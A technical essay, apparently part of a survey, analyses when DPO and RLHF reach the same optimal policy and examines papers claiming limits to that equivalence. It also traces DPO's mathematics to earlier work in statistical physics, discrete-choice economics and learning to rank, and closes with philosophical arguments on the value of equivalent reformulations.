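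DPO also approaches 100% if its data cover every answer and always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Almost any method that consistently rewards correct answers does the same, so the shared limit is weak evidence of a special link between GRPO and DPO. When rewards are graded or GRPO includes a KL penalty, the comparison requires a fuller account of GRPO's optimum. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) examines that optimum and compares it with RLHF's, in which the reference policy is multiplied by the exponentiated reward.

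The two papers therefore use different standards. Wu, Ma and colleagues rely on the shared contrastive form of the gradients, which is a weaker condition than equal expected gradients. Gaikwad says he tests for equal rankings, but his witness tests whether a pair's weight stays fixed when its group changes. Neither result justifies replacing GRPO's fresh samples with a fixed set of comparisons, because the exact agreement at the first step is between updates on the same pair, and GRPO draws its pairs from the current policy.

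## When DPO and RLHF do and do not give the same policy

The best-known equivalence in this literature, between RLHF and DPO, also holds only under certain conditions. The derivation of DPO assumes the policy can be any distribution over answers, but a real language model can't represent every distribution. Swamy and colleagues prove in two theorems what the equivalence requires of models with limited capacity.

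### What the equivalence requires

The simpler theorem leaves out the reference policy. RLHF then maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(y)] + H(\pi)$, where $\hat r$ is the fitted reward model and $H$ is the entropy, a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The direct method scores each answer by $\log \pi(y)$ and picks the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model.

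Suppose the two model classes match, so that the reward model can express exactly the functions $\log\pi$ for policies $\pi$ in the policy class. Both methods then search the same set of functions for the best fit to the same choices. If optimization is exact, they find the same function, $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the direct method's policy. RLHF still has its reinforcement learning step to do, but the objective is now

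$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y) - \log\pi(y)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

which is highest at $\pi = \hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning returns the policy that the direct method had already found.

Swamy and colleagues summarize this as "MLE [maximum likelihood estimation] is invariant to reparameterization". If a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, the best estimate of its chance of heads is 0.7. Estimating the log odds instead gives 0.847, which converts back to 0.7. This agreement depends on both descriptions covering the same coins. If the log odds had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the best estimate would be 0.5, or a 62% chance of heads. The equivalence of RLHF and DPO likewise depends on matching classes, not on the amount of data or how much of the answer space the comparisons cover.

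The other theorem restores the reference policy and also requires realizability. With $\beta = 1$, RLHF's ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r}$, and therefore to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\hat\pi$. In the earlier three-answer example, the rewards (1, 2, 0) give $\hat\pi$ = (0.245, 0.665, 0.090). Multiplying by the reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and normalizing gives (0.360, 0.587, 0.053), the same optimum as before. A policy with one adjustable score per answer can represent this product. A smaller model might be able to represent both factors but not their product. The theorem therefore assumes that the policy class contains the best policy among all distributions, both with the reference and without it.

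Developers usually give the reward model the same architecture as the policy, and often start both from the same checkpoint, so it is a plausible approximation to treat the reward and policy classes as matching. This makes it harder to explain why RLHF gets better results than DPO in practice. Fitting a reward model can lose information from the comparisons but cannot add any, and sampling from the policy adds none either. Given the theorems, the possible explanations narrow to the ways real training breaks their conditions.

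### When the policy cannot express the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when realizability fails. Each policy has its own implicit reward, so a limited policy class can express only a limited set of rewards, $\mathcal{R}$. Let $n_{y,y'}$ be the number of times that people compared $y$ with $y'$, and let $p_r$ be the choice probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns under reward $r$. With unlimited data, DPO finds

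$$\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y')\big),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. This is a projection of the true reward onto the set $\mathcal{R}$. If $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{R}$, every term can be zero at once and the counts have no effect. Otherwise a better fit on one pair costs accuracy on another, and the counts decide which pairs DPO fits well.

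Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards (2, 3, 1), so people tend to prefer B to A and A to C. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $(e^{\theta}, e^{-\theta}, 1)$. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$ and gives all three answers equal probability. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are $(\beta\theta, -\beta\theta, 0)$, and no value of $\theta$ reproduces the differences between the true rewards.

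Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. The true difference between these answers is 1 and the implicit difference is $\beta\theta$, so DPO sets $\beta\theta$ close to 1. That fits the A–C comparisons, but it moves B, the best answer, in the wrong direction. With $\beta = 1$, the outcomes are as follows.

| Method and data | $\theta$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
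| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only A–C compared | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, A–C ten times as common as each other pair | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 |

DPO makes the policy worse than the reference once A–C comparisons are about 3.65 times as common as each of the others. More data in the same proportions or a better optimizer would not help, because these policies exactly minimize the loss with unlimited data. RLHF with the true reward can't have this problem. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores at least as well on the RLHF objective must have at least as high an expected reward.

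Every policy in this class except the reference gets some pair wrong. The order is A, C, B when $\theta$ is positive and B, C, A when it is negative. Even RLHF's policy ranks C above A. Gopalan and colleagues emphasize that DPO reverses the preference between A and B, but the more important difference is that RLHF's mistake depends on the effect on expected reward, while DPO's depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

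The comparison also gives RLHF an advantage, since Gopalan and colleagues assume that its reward model has learned the true reward. If the reward model could express only rewards of the form $(t, -t, 0)$, then fitting it to A–C comparisons would give $t = 1$, and reinforcement learning would take the policy to $\theta = 1$, where DPO also ends. Swamy and colleagues' equivalence for matching classes therefore still applies. DPO's error here comes from fitting preferences with a reward that is too limited, not from skipping reinforcement learning. RLHF avoids this error only if its reward model can represent the true reward better than the policy can.

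In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) also study what happens when the models cannot represent what they need to. According to Gopalan and colleagues, that paper includes an example in which DPO never moves from the reference policy. The A–C example goes further because DPO ends up worse than the reference policy.

The analysis also led to a new method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to each answer's implicit reward and allows only corrections that would not change RLHF's solution. In the example, A and B must receive the same correction. This is because the policy stays near the reference when $\beta$ is large, and changing $\theta$ then doesn't affect the probability of C to a first approximation, so RLHF depends only on the reward difference between A and B. Raising both by 1.5 relative to C, with $\beta\theta = -0.5$,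 gives rewards of (1, 2, 0), which match all the true differences. The result then no longer depends on the counts, and $\beta\theta = -0.5$ is also the RLHF solution for large $\beta$.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO was not the best method in every test; for example, IPO improved a smaller Llama model more in one of them. The results support AuxDPO as a method, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation, since AuxDPO also adds two trainable variables for every comparison. A more direct test would change how often each pair appears in the data and check whether DPO's policy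 shifts as the projection formula predicts.

### A proposed condition on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different limit. Their paper, published at ICML 2026, contains a theorem that the two methods optimize equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} > -\frac{r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

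For DPO and RLHF to give the same policy, the reference policy must not favour the worse answer too strongly. If this were right, the two methods would give different policies in the cases where the model most needs correction.

A prompt with two answers is enough to test the theorem. Let the better answer have a reward one point higher, let $\beta = 1$, and let the reference policy give it a probability of 0.1 and the other answer 0.9. The left side of the condition is $\log(1/9) \approx -2.20$ and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. RLHF's optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of

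$$\frac{0.1\,e}{0.1\,e + 0.9} \approx 0.232.$$

As before, a one-point difference means that people choose the better answer 73.1% of the time, so with unlimited data DPO's loss at a margin of $m$ is

$$-0.731\,\log\sigma(m) - 0.269\,\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest at $m = 1$. The log ratio of the two probabilities is then −2.20 + 1 = −1.20, so the better answer again has a probability of 0.232. The two methods have the same optimum even though the condition fails. DPO has no incentive to go further, either. The loss is 0.693 at the reference policy, 0.582 at the optimum and 0.696 at a policy that gives both answers 50%.

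Yang and colleagues explain the discrepancy in their appendix. In the main text, they call their condition essential for substituting the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry model. In the appendix, they concede that the substitution "holds regardless of the sign" and say the condition is necessary for the two objectives to be equivalent. They argue that DPO's loss always falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, so its optimum lies at infinity, while RLHF's is finite.

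That is true only if every recorded choice favours the same answer. To prove that the methods differ when the condition fails, Yang and colleagues start from RLHF's optimal policy, make the preferred answer slightly more likely and show that DPO's loss falls. But they count only the comparisons that this answer won. With a reward difference of 1, it loses 26.9% of the time, and making it more likely raises the loss on those comparisons. At RLHF's optimum, the loss falls on the wins and rises on the defeats at rates proportional to 0.731 × 0.269 and 0.269 × 0.731, so the two effects cancel exactly.

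The same argument would also show that DPO and RLHF differ when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. For example, if the reference policy gives each answer 50%, the condition holds and RLHF's optimum gives the better answer 73.1%. With one-sided labels, making that answer even more likely still lowers DPO's loss. For the half that says the methods agree, Yang and colleagues use the true choice probabilities, which include the comparisons that the better answer loses, so the two halves rely on different kinds of data. With unlimited data from the Bradley-Terry model, the optima agree whether or not the condition holds. With one-sided labels, DPO's loss on the pair has no finite minimum in either case. Later in the same appendix, Yang and colleagues write DPO's optimum with RLHF's formula.

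One-sided labels are common because many datasets contain only one judgement per pair. The problem they cause for DPO was already known and was the reason for IPO's finite target. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reported that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite magnitude, and Yang and colleagues cite it for this. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) showed that with one label per pair, the minimizers of DPO's loss do not depend on the reference policy for any value of $\beta$. In RLHF, a reward model fitted to the same one-sided labels would also push the reward difference towards infinity. Yang and colleagues find a finite optimum for RLHF because they give it the true reward, while DPO learns from the labels.

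They also argue that training can get stuck while the worse answer is still more likely, because DPO's gradient weakens as the margin grows. In the two-answer example with one-sided labels, the weight on each comparison falls from 0.5 at the reference policy to 0.1 where the answers become equally likely, so training slows by a factor of five but does not stop. With labels in the true proportions, training stops at a probability of 0.232, because that is the optimum of both methods.

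Their condition instead correctly describes when the optimal policy ranks a pair of answers as people do. In the example, training raises the probability of the better answer from 10% to 23%, but the model still gives the worse answer most of the time. Yang and colleagues show clearly why a policy optimized for human preferences may not favour the preferred answer. The problem comes from the KL penalty in the objective that RLHF and DPO share, so it affects both equally. A developer could put the better answer ahead by lowering $\beta$ below about 0.455. At $\beta = 0.4$, the model gives the better answer 57% of the time.

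Yang and colleagues instead propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which makes training separate the answers further by subtracting an extra term from DPO's margin. The term is a constant $\gamma$ times the sum of the reciprocals of the two reference probabilities. Here that sum is 11.1, so $\gamma = 0.108$ makes the two answers equally likely, and a larger value makes the better one more likely. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, a Llama 3 8B model trained with CPO won 32.6% of comparisons, against 28.9% with DPO and 30.0% with SimPO. CPO's 90% confidence interval overlaps SimPO's but not DPO's. CPO may be useful even though the theorem that motivated it is wrong, because adding a margin does not depend on DPO and RLHF having different optima.

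The criticism of DPO that Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) make in *Explicit Preference Optimization* also applies to RLHF. They prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO's and IPO's, cannot improve the policy on some prompts without moving it away from the reference on others where the reference is already ideal. Suppose the reference gives the more popular of two answers a probability of 73.1%, matching the share of people who choose it. With $\beta = 1$, DPO raises this probability to 88.1%. RLHF has the same optimum, so it makes the same change. This is a fault if the model should reproduce the spread of human choices, but not if it should favour the more popular answer, which is what the KL-penalized objective is designed to do.

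### Constraints on learning

Real training also limits which policies a model can reach. Hu, He and Wipf list early stopping, weight decay, dropout and machine precision, along with the limits of the architecture. They prove that the RLHF and DPO losses can then have different minimizers even when RLHF uses the true reward. For prompts with two answers, equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the losses reduce to

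$$\text{RLHF: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \text{DPO: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

up to constants. Both are zero when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. If a constraint puts $\pi^*$ out of reach, the policy has to settle for the nearest one available, and the two directions of KL divergence measure distance differently.

Their proof shows only that the minimizers need not agree, and doesn't give a constraint that separates them. Some constraints don't, such as a cap on the probability of the better answer when there is a single prompt with two answers, where both methods reach the cap. But suppose the policy cannot tell two equally common prompts apart, and people choose the first answer 90% of the time on one and 50% on the other. DPO pools the choices and gives the first answer 70%. RLHF averages the reward differences, 2.20 and 0, to get 1.10, which corresponds to 75%.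 This example fits the setting of the proof and completes it. The difference depends on the reward model being able to tell the prompts apart. If it could not, it would learn one reward difference from the pooled choices, and RLHF would also give 70%.

Hu, He and Wipf tested how constraints affect the two methods on a small problem with three answers. They added the same penalty on the size of the policy's probabilities to the DPO and RLHF losses. The methods learned nearly identical policies without the penalty, and the policies moved apart as the penalty grew. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fixed penalty separates any two losses that share a minimum but differ in steepness. Even a loss and its double would give different policies, since the penalty counts for less against the larger one.

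With one label per pair, DPO's loss would eventually drive the policy to ignore the reference, so developers stop training before that happens. The policy they deploy is therefore not the minimizer that the equivalence describes, and its distance from the reference depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on $\beta$. Hu, He and Wipf conclude that the link to RLHF cannot fully explain DPO's success in practice, and that researchers should study how the loss behaves under the constraints of real training.

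Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed this argument in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, an AISTATS paper. An earlier workshop version had a stronger title, *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization*. "Interpretations" fits the result better than "foundations" because the constraints do not change DPO's loss and only weaken one reason for expecting it to work.

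Kong and colleagues also derive DPO again without mentioning rewards or reinforcement learning. The preprint by Hu, He and Wipf gives the steps. For each comparison, take the ratio of the rejected answer's probability to the preferred answer's, once under the policy and once under the reference, and raise both ratios to the power $\beta/2$. Treat the results as two draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and an unknown variance. Choosing the best variance for each pair leaves the loss

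$$\log\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}\right)^{\beta} + \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}\right)^{\beta}\right],$$

which equals DPO's loss plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. Nobody thinks that human choices follow this Gaussian model, and Hu, He and Wipf say so. The derivation is useful because it connects DPO to older work on estimation from noisy data, where similar logarithmic losses are common. In that reading, the reference term acts like a noise level. When the reference strongly favours the rejected answer, the loss is less sharply curved.

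*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) derives the same loss from another problem, in which the KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. It proves that under this problem's optimal policy, both the preferred and the rejected answer tend to become less likely, which developers often see happen with DPO. Since the loss follows from at least three different starting points, deriving it from RLHF cannot by itself show that a model trained with DPO will behave like one trained with RLHF.

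### What the limits add

Some of these limits are more useful to a developer than the equivalence they qualify. If DPO and RLHF always had the same optimum, a developer could choose between them on cost and ease of training alone. Gopalan and colleagues show that the mix of comparisons also matters, even with unlimited data. A developer using DPO could therefore collect more comparisons between good answers, or give the existing ones more weight, instead of adding more pairs of the kind that already dominate the dataset.

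A claimed limit can be as wrong as a claimed equivalence, and the error may be as easy to miss. A few lines are enough to show that the theorem of Yang and colleagues fails on a prompt with two answers. Such a check must give both methods the same information. If RLHF receives the true reward while DPO learns from a handful of labels, or if the reward model can express more than the policy, the methods may well produce different policies. That difference comes from what each method was given, and it might disappear if RLHF had to learn its reward from the same labels with an equally limited model.

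## Earlier derivations of the same mathematics, and what a reformulation can add

DPO combines a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, a way to recover reward differences from a policy, and a logistic loss on preference pairs. Physicists, economists and statisticians had versions of all three long before anyone trained a language model on preferences. Comparing their formulas with the modern ones shows how much Rafailov and colleagues added.

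### The tilted optimum

RLHF's optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, an operation that statisticians call exponential tilting. The oldest version comes from statistical physics. Suppose a system has states $i$ with energies $E_i$. By the Gibbs variational principle, its distribution at temperature $T$ is the one with the lowest free energy, which is average energy minus $T$ times entropy:

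$$F(p) = \sum_i p_i E_i + T\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i^* \propto e^{-E_i/T}.$$

The modern formula is $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Replacing the energy with $-r$ and the temperature with $\beta$ turns the physicists' problem into RLHF with a uniform reference policy.

Other reference policies need one more substitution. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the same principle for a chooser who gives each option $a$ a score $x_a$ and also values the entropy $H$ of the choice:

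$$\max_q \Big\{\sum_a q_a x_a + H(q)\Big\} = \log\sum_a e^{x_a}, \qquad q_a^* \propto e^{x_a}.$$

With $x_a = r(a)/\beta + \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$, the left side is RLHF's objective divided by $\beta$. The reference policy therefore acts as an extra reward for answers that were already likely. In the earlier three-answer example, the scores $x_a$ are 0.307, 0.796 and −1.609, and the right side is 1.329, the optimal value of the RLHF objective.

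Reinforcement learning researchers also had the formula with a reference policy. Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altün introduced relative entropy policy search in 2010 to stop a policy from changing too much in one update. They maximized expected reward subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence from the old behaviour $q$. For a single decision the solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto q(a)\,e^{r(a)/\eta},$$

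where $\eta$ is the multiplier that enforces the limit. In the three-answer example, a limit of about 0.205 gives $\eta = 1$ and the same policy as RLHF with $\beta = 1$. The developer sets the size of the change in one method and its price in the other. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the optimum again for language models and calls its structure "classical" in this older work.

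Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning applies the idea to sequences of decisions, with an entropy bonus at every step. Its optimal policy is $\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If a complete answer counts as one action, no later actions follow, so $Q$ is just the reward and the formula is the same as the one from physics. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), researchers began adding entropy bonuses in 1991 as a practical trick to keep a program exploring, and only decades later gave them a foundation in decision theory.

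### Recovering rewards from choices

Economists studied the same formula in the opposite direction, inferring what people value from the choices they make. In Daniel McFadden's model from the 1970s, a person's utility for an option is a value $v(a)$ plus a private shock that the researcher can't see. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the person chooses $a$ with probability $e^{v(a)}/\sum_b e^{v(b)}$. In 1987, John Rust extended the model to people who plan ahead and applied it to a manager's decisions about when to replace bus engines. Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice models.

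V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that the choice probabilities determine the differences in long-run value. With Gumbel shocks the relation is

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(b \mid s),$$

and the corresponding step in DPO is

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}.$$

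Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that Hotz and Miller used the relation to estimate utilities without repeatedly solving the decision-maker's planning problem. DPO uses it for a similar purpose, skipping an optimization by working from the probabilities that optimization would produce.

Rawat illustrates DPO's version with a small model of the bus engine. The engine has low or high mileage, and each period the manager keeps or replaces it. Rawat treats the mileage as the prompt and the action as the answer, and sets $\beta = 0.5$.

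| Mileage | Action | Reward | Reference policy | Optimal policy | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | keep | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.968 | 0.239 |
| Low | replace | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.032 | −1.261 |
| High | keep | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.730 | 0.301 |
| High | replace | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.270 | −0.399 |

At each mileage, the recovered rewards have the correct difference between actions, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high. But comparisons between mileages can be wrong. The true reward for keeping the engine is 0.8 higher at low mileage than at high, while the recovered reward is slightly lower. Similarly, a developer who uses DPO's implicit rewards to compare answers to different prompts can rank them in the wrong order.

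This calculation leaves out the future, which a real manager would consider because replacing the engine guarantees low mileage next period. Suppose the manager values the next period at 0.9 of the present one and has mean-zero Gumbel shocks of unit scale, and that a low-mileage engine, if kept, wears to high mileage half the time. The manager then has a 51% chance of keeping a high-mileage engine, compared with 67% for a manager who ignores the future. The log odds of 51% are about 0.05, which is the difference in long-run value between keeping and replacing the engine. To recover the reward difference of 0.7, an economist has to add back 0.65, the discounted advantage of starting the next period with low mileage. DPO avoids this step because it treats the whole answer as one decision.

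Machine learning researchers call the economists' problem inverse reinforcement learning. They usually assume that the agent has no private shocks and instead receives a bonus for the entropy of its choices. Kang proves that the two models are equivalent when the shocks are independent Gumbel variables with mean zero and unit scale and the entropy bonus has a weight of one. For any rewards and discount factor, they then have the same long-run values, choice probabilities and distribution over everything the researcher observes. If the shocks have a different mean, all the values shift by the same amount and the choice probabilities don't change.

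No quantity of ordinary records could therefore distinguish the two models, although they describe different people. The economists' manager knows which action is best each time and looks random only to someone who can't see the shocks, while the other manager does randomize. Kang's proof, in a set of lecture notes, is openly labelled as a re-derivation. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, credit the equivalence to a 2015 paper by Ermon and colleagues.

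The older problem also contains DPO's rule about which rewards are interchangeable. Van der Laan and colleagues state that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by

$$c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(s') \mid s,a\big],$$

where $c$ is any function of the state, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0$, only $c(s)$ remains. That is the amount depending on the prompt alone by which Rafailov and colleagues allow equivalent rewards to differ.

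### The logistic loss on pairs

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive strength $s_i$ and set the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ turns this probability into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, the form used in RLHF. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already published the same model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players from incomplete tournaments.

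In 2005 Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft used the model to train a neural network, RankNet, to order search results. The network gives each result a score. If $o$ is the difference between two scores and $\bar P$ is the target probability that the first result should rank higher, the loss is

$$C = -\bar P\,o + \log(1+e^{o}).$$

When $\bar P = 1$, this equals $\log(1+e^{-o})$. Developers train reward models with this loss, and it becomes DPO's loss if $o$ is the margin between two implicit rewards. RankNet also allowed targets between 0 and 1, which keep the scores from drifting apart without limit. Developers who could estimate how often people would prefer an answer therefore had a remedy for one-sided labels eighteen years before DPO.

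### What was left for DPO to add

Dynamic discrete choice has one chooser. The manager whose decisions fill the records is also the person whose values the economist wants to learn. DPO has two, an annotator who picks between answers and a language model that writes them. The Bradley-Terry model connects the annotator's choices to a reward, and the tilted optimum connects that reward to the best policy. Eliminating the reward leaves a direct relation between the two choosers:

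$$\log\frac{p(y \succ y')}{p(y' \succ y)} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\right].$$

With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy's odds of one answer against another are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the annotators' odds. In the three-answer example, the reference odds of B against A are 0.3 to 0.5, or 0.6, and annotators prefer B to A by 2.72 to 1. The product is 1.63, which is the ratio of the optimal probabilities, 0.587 for B and 0.360 for A.

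In DPO, the policy in this relation doesn't exist when training begins. Economists infer the reward from behaviour they observe, whereas DPO uses the formula to find a policy and never needs the reward. The cancellation of the partition function also matters more in DPO, because a language model's partition function is a sum over every possible text, whereas the bus manager's has only two terms and is easy to compute.

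Reinforcement learning came closer to this combination than economics did. At the optimum, $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ has the same value for every answer to a prompt. In 2017 and 2018, Nachum and colleagues trained policies by penalizing violations of a multi-step condition of this kind, as Zhang and Zhang (2026) note in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*. Their method relied on known rewards, whereas DPO learns from comparisons because the rewards are unknown.

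The new part of DPO's mathematics was combining earlier formulas and using the result to train language models without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues also had to show that the resulting loss trained good models. This did not follow from the earlier formulas, which describe an exact optimum that real training does not reach.

### Rediscovery, and what equivalent theories are good for

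Rediscovery is common in science. The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1961 that most discoveries have multiple independent discoverers, and that those that seem to have only one often turn out to have had others. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 cases of multiple discovery, 179 of which had two discoverers. Merton counted at least 32 results in the physicist Lord Kelvin's work alone that other people had also found. A re-derivation is therefore weak evidence that its authors are careless or unoriginal.

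Kang and colleagues describe an example close to preference learning. Economists need an extra assumption to identify a unique reward from behaviour, such as a known reward for one action in each state. Magnac and Thesmar published the relevant condition in 2002, and Cao and colleagues rediscovered it for inverse reinforcement learning in 2021. Machine learning researchers could have found the condition earlier if they had known the economists' name for the problem.

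In his counts, Merton assumed that the discoverers had found the same thing. The historian Thomas Kuhn had questioned this in 1959 for the conservation of energy, whose supposed co-discoverers had reached rather different conclusions. The same difficulty arises with DPO, because its inversion formula could be called a rediscovery of Hotz and Miller's relation if we compare only the mathematics, but a different result if we also consider what each formula was for.

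In his Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Space-Time View of Quantum Electrodynamics*, Feynman (1965) argued that several versions of the same theory are worth having because they can agree in every prediction and still suggest different changes to someone trying to go beyond them. His own work was an example. He and John Wheeler had rewritten classical electrodynamics without fields, so that charges acted on one another directly across time. This version had no Hamiltonian, the function physicists normally used to turn a classical theory into a quantum one, but it did have a principle of least action. Feynman looked for a way to build quantum mechanics from the action, and this led him to path integrals.

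Proving that two approaches agree can also help. *Respecting Boundaries* (2023) lists several equivalences that arguably aided progress in physics, including the one between Feynman's and Julian Schwinger's versions of quantum electrodynamics. In the study of choices, for example, economists could attach reliable confidence intervals to their estimates but usually had to assume a simple formula for the reward, while machine learning researchers could fit flexible rewards but generally had no such intervals. Because the two fields share a model, van der Laan and colleagues were recently able to develop confidence intervals for flexible rewards.

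Feynman's point concerns what a theorist does next. The philosopher Josh Hunt argues in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations* (2020) that a reformulation can improve understanding even of things people could already explain, when it changes what someone needs to know, or what is enough to know, to give the explanation. He compares the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the same motions. If a spinning top has a symmetry, one of its momenta never changes. In the Hamiltonian version, a physicist can replace that momentum with a constant and stop tracking one of the variables, but in the Lagrangian version the corresponding velocity can still vary, so the variable stays in the problem.

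Hunt's condition excludes mere changes of notation, such as writing V for the digit 5 everywhere, which would leave every calculation as it was. But in *Symmetry and Reformulation*, Hunt includes the change from Roman to Arabic numerals among his examples of reformulations that improve understanding. With Arabic numerals, a person who knows the products of single digits can multiply numbers of any size.

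On the opposing view, equivalent formulations differ only in convenience. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) describes fully equivalent theories as "mere reformulations" of one theory, with only verbal disagreements between them. If two formulations have the same content, anyone with enough patience can derive the same results from either. A further argument comes from the philosopher Kareem Khalifa, who holds that understanding why something happens amounts to knowing a good explanation of it, and equivalent theories give the same explanations. Hunt replies that people can grasp an explanation only in some particular form, so a substantial change of form changes their understanding.

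This reply won't persuade everyone, because needing to know less can fairly be called a convenience. Hunt also concedes that the line between trivial and substantial changes is hard to draw. The disagreement matters most for a result that nobody has used yet. On Hunt's account, such a result can already be an achievement if it shows that an explanation needs less than people thought. Someone who values only convenience wouldn't call it an achievement until it had saved someone work.

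### Applying the two views to DPO

DPO meets Hunt's condition. To take a training step on a comparison, a developer needs only the probabilities of the two answers under the policy and the reference policy, not the reward of either answer, the partition function or fresh samples from the policy. Hunt discusses a close parallel, Feynman diagrams, which let physicists ignore a vast number of terms in a calculation that would vanish anyway. DPO's subtraction likewise lets developers ignore the partition function, which cancels out.

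A defender of the convenience view can accept all of this and say that DPO saves labour. That labour includes a sum over every possible text, which could never be finished, so both views support calling DPO a conceptual advance.

Hunt's condition and the convenience view lead to different assessments of the Gaussian derivation by Hu, He and Wipf, which reaches DPO's loss without mentioning rewards or reinforcement learning. The derivation meets Hunt's condition because it shows that the RLHF objective isn't needed to derive the loss. On the convenience view, it has added little so far, since the loss is the same and developers train with it in the same way.

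The subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", suggests a larger discovery than the algebra supports. Any policy, even a model with random weights, has an implicit reward relative to any reference policy that gives its answers some probability. The paper's useful finding was that developers can fit this reward directly to human choices.

Feynman's test asks what a formulation suggests next. People who see DPO as binary classification can borrow other classification losses, as Tang and colleagues did in their general family. Zhang and Zhang started from the equal-value condition at the optimum instead. They define an adjusted reward $R_i = r_i - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i)}$ for each of $m$ answers to a prompt and train the policy to remove the differences between them:

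$$\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e^{R_i/\beta}\Big) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m R_i.$$

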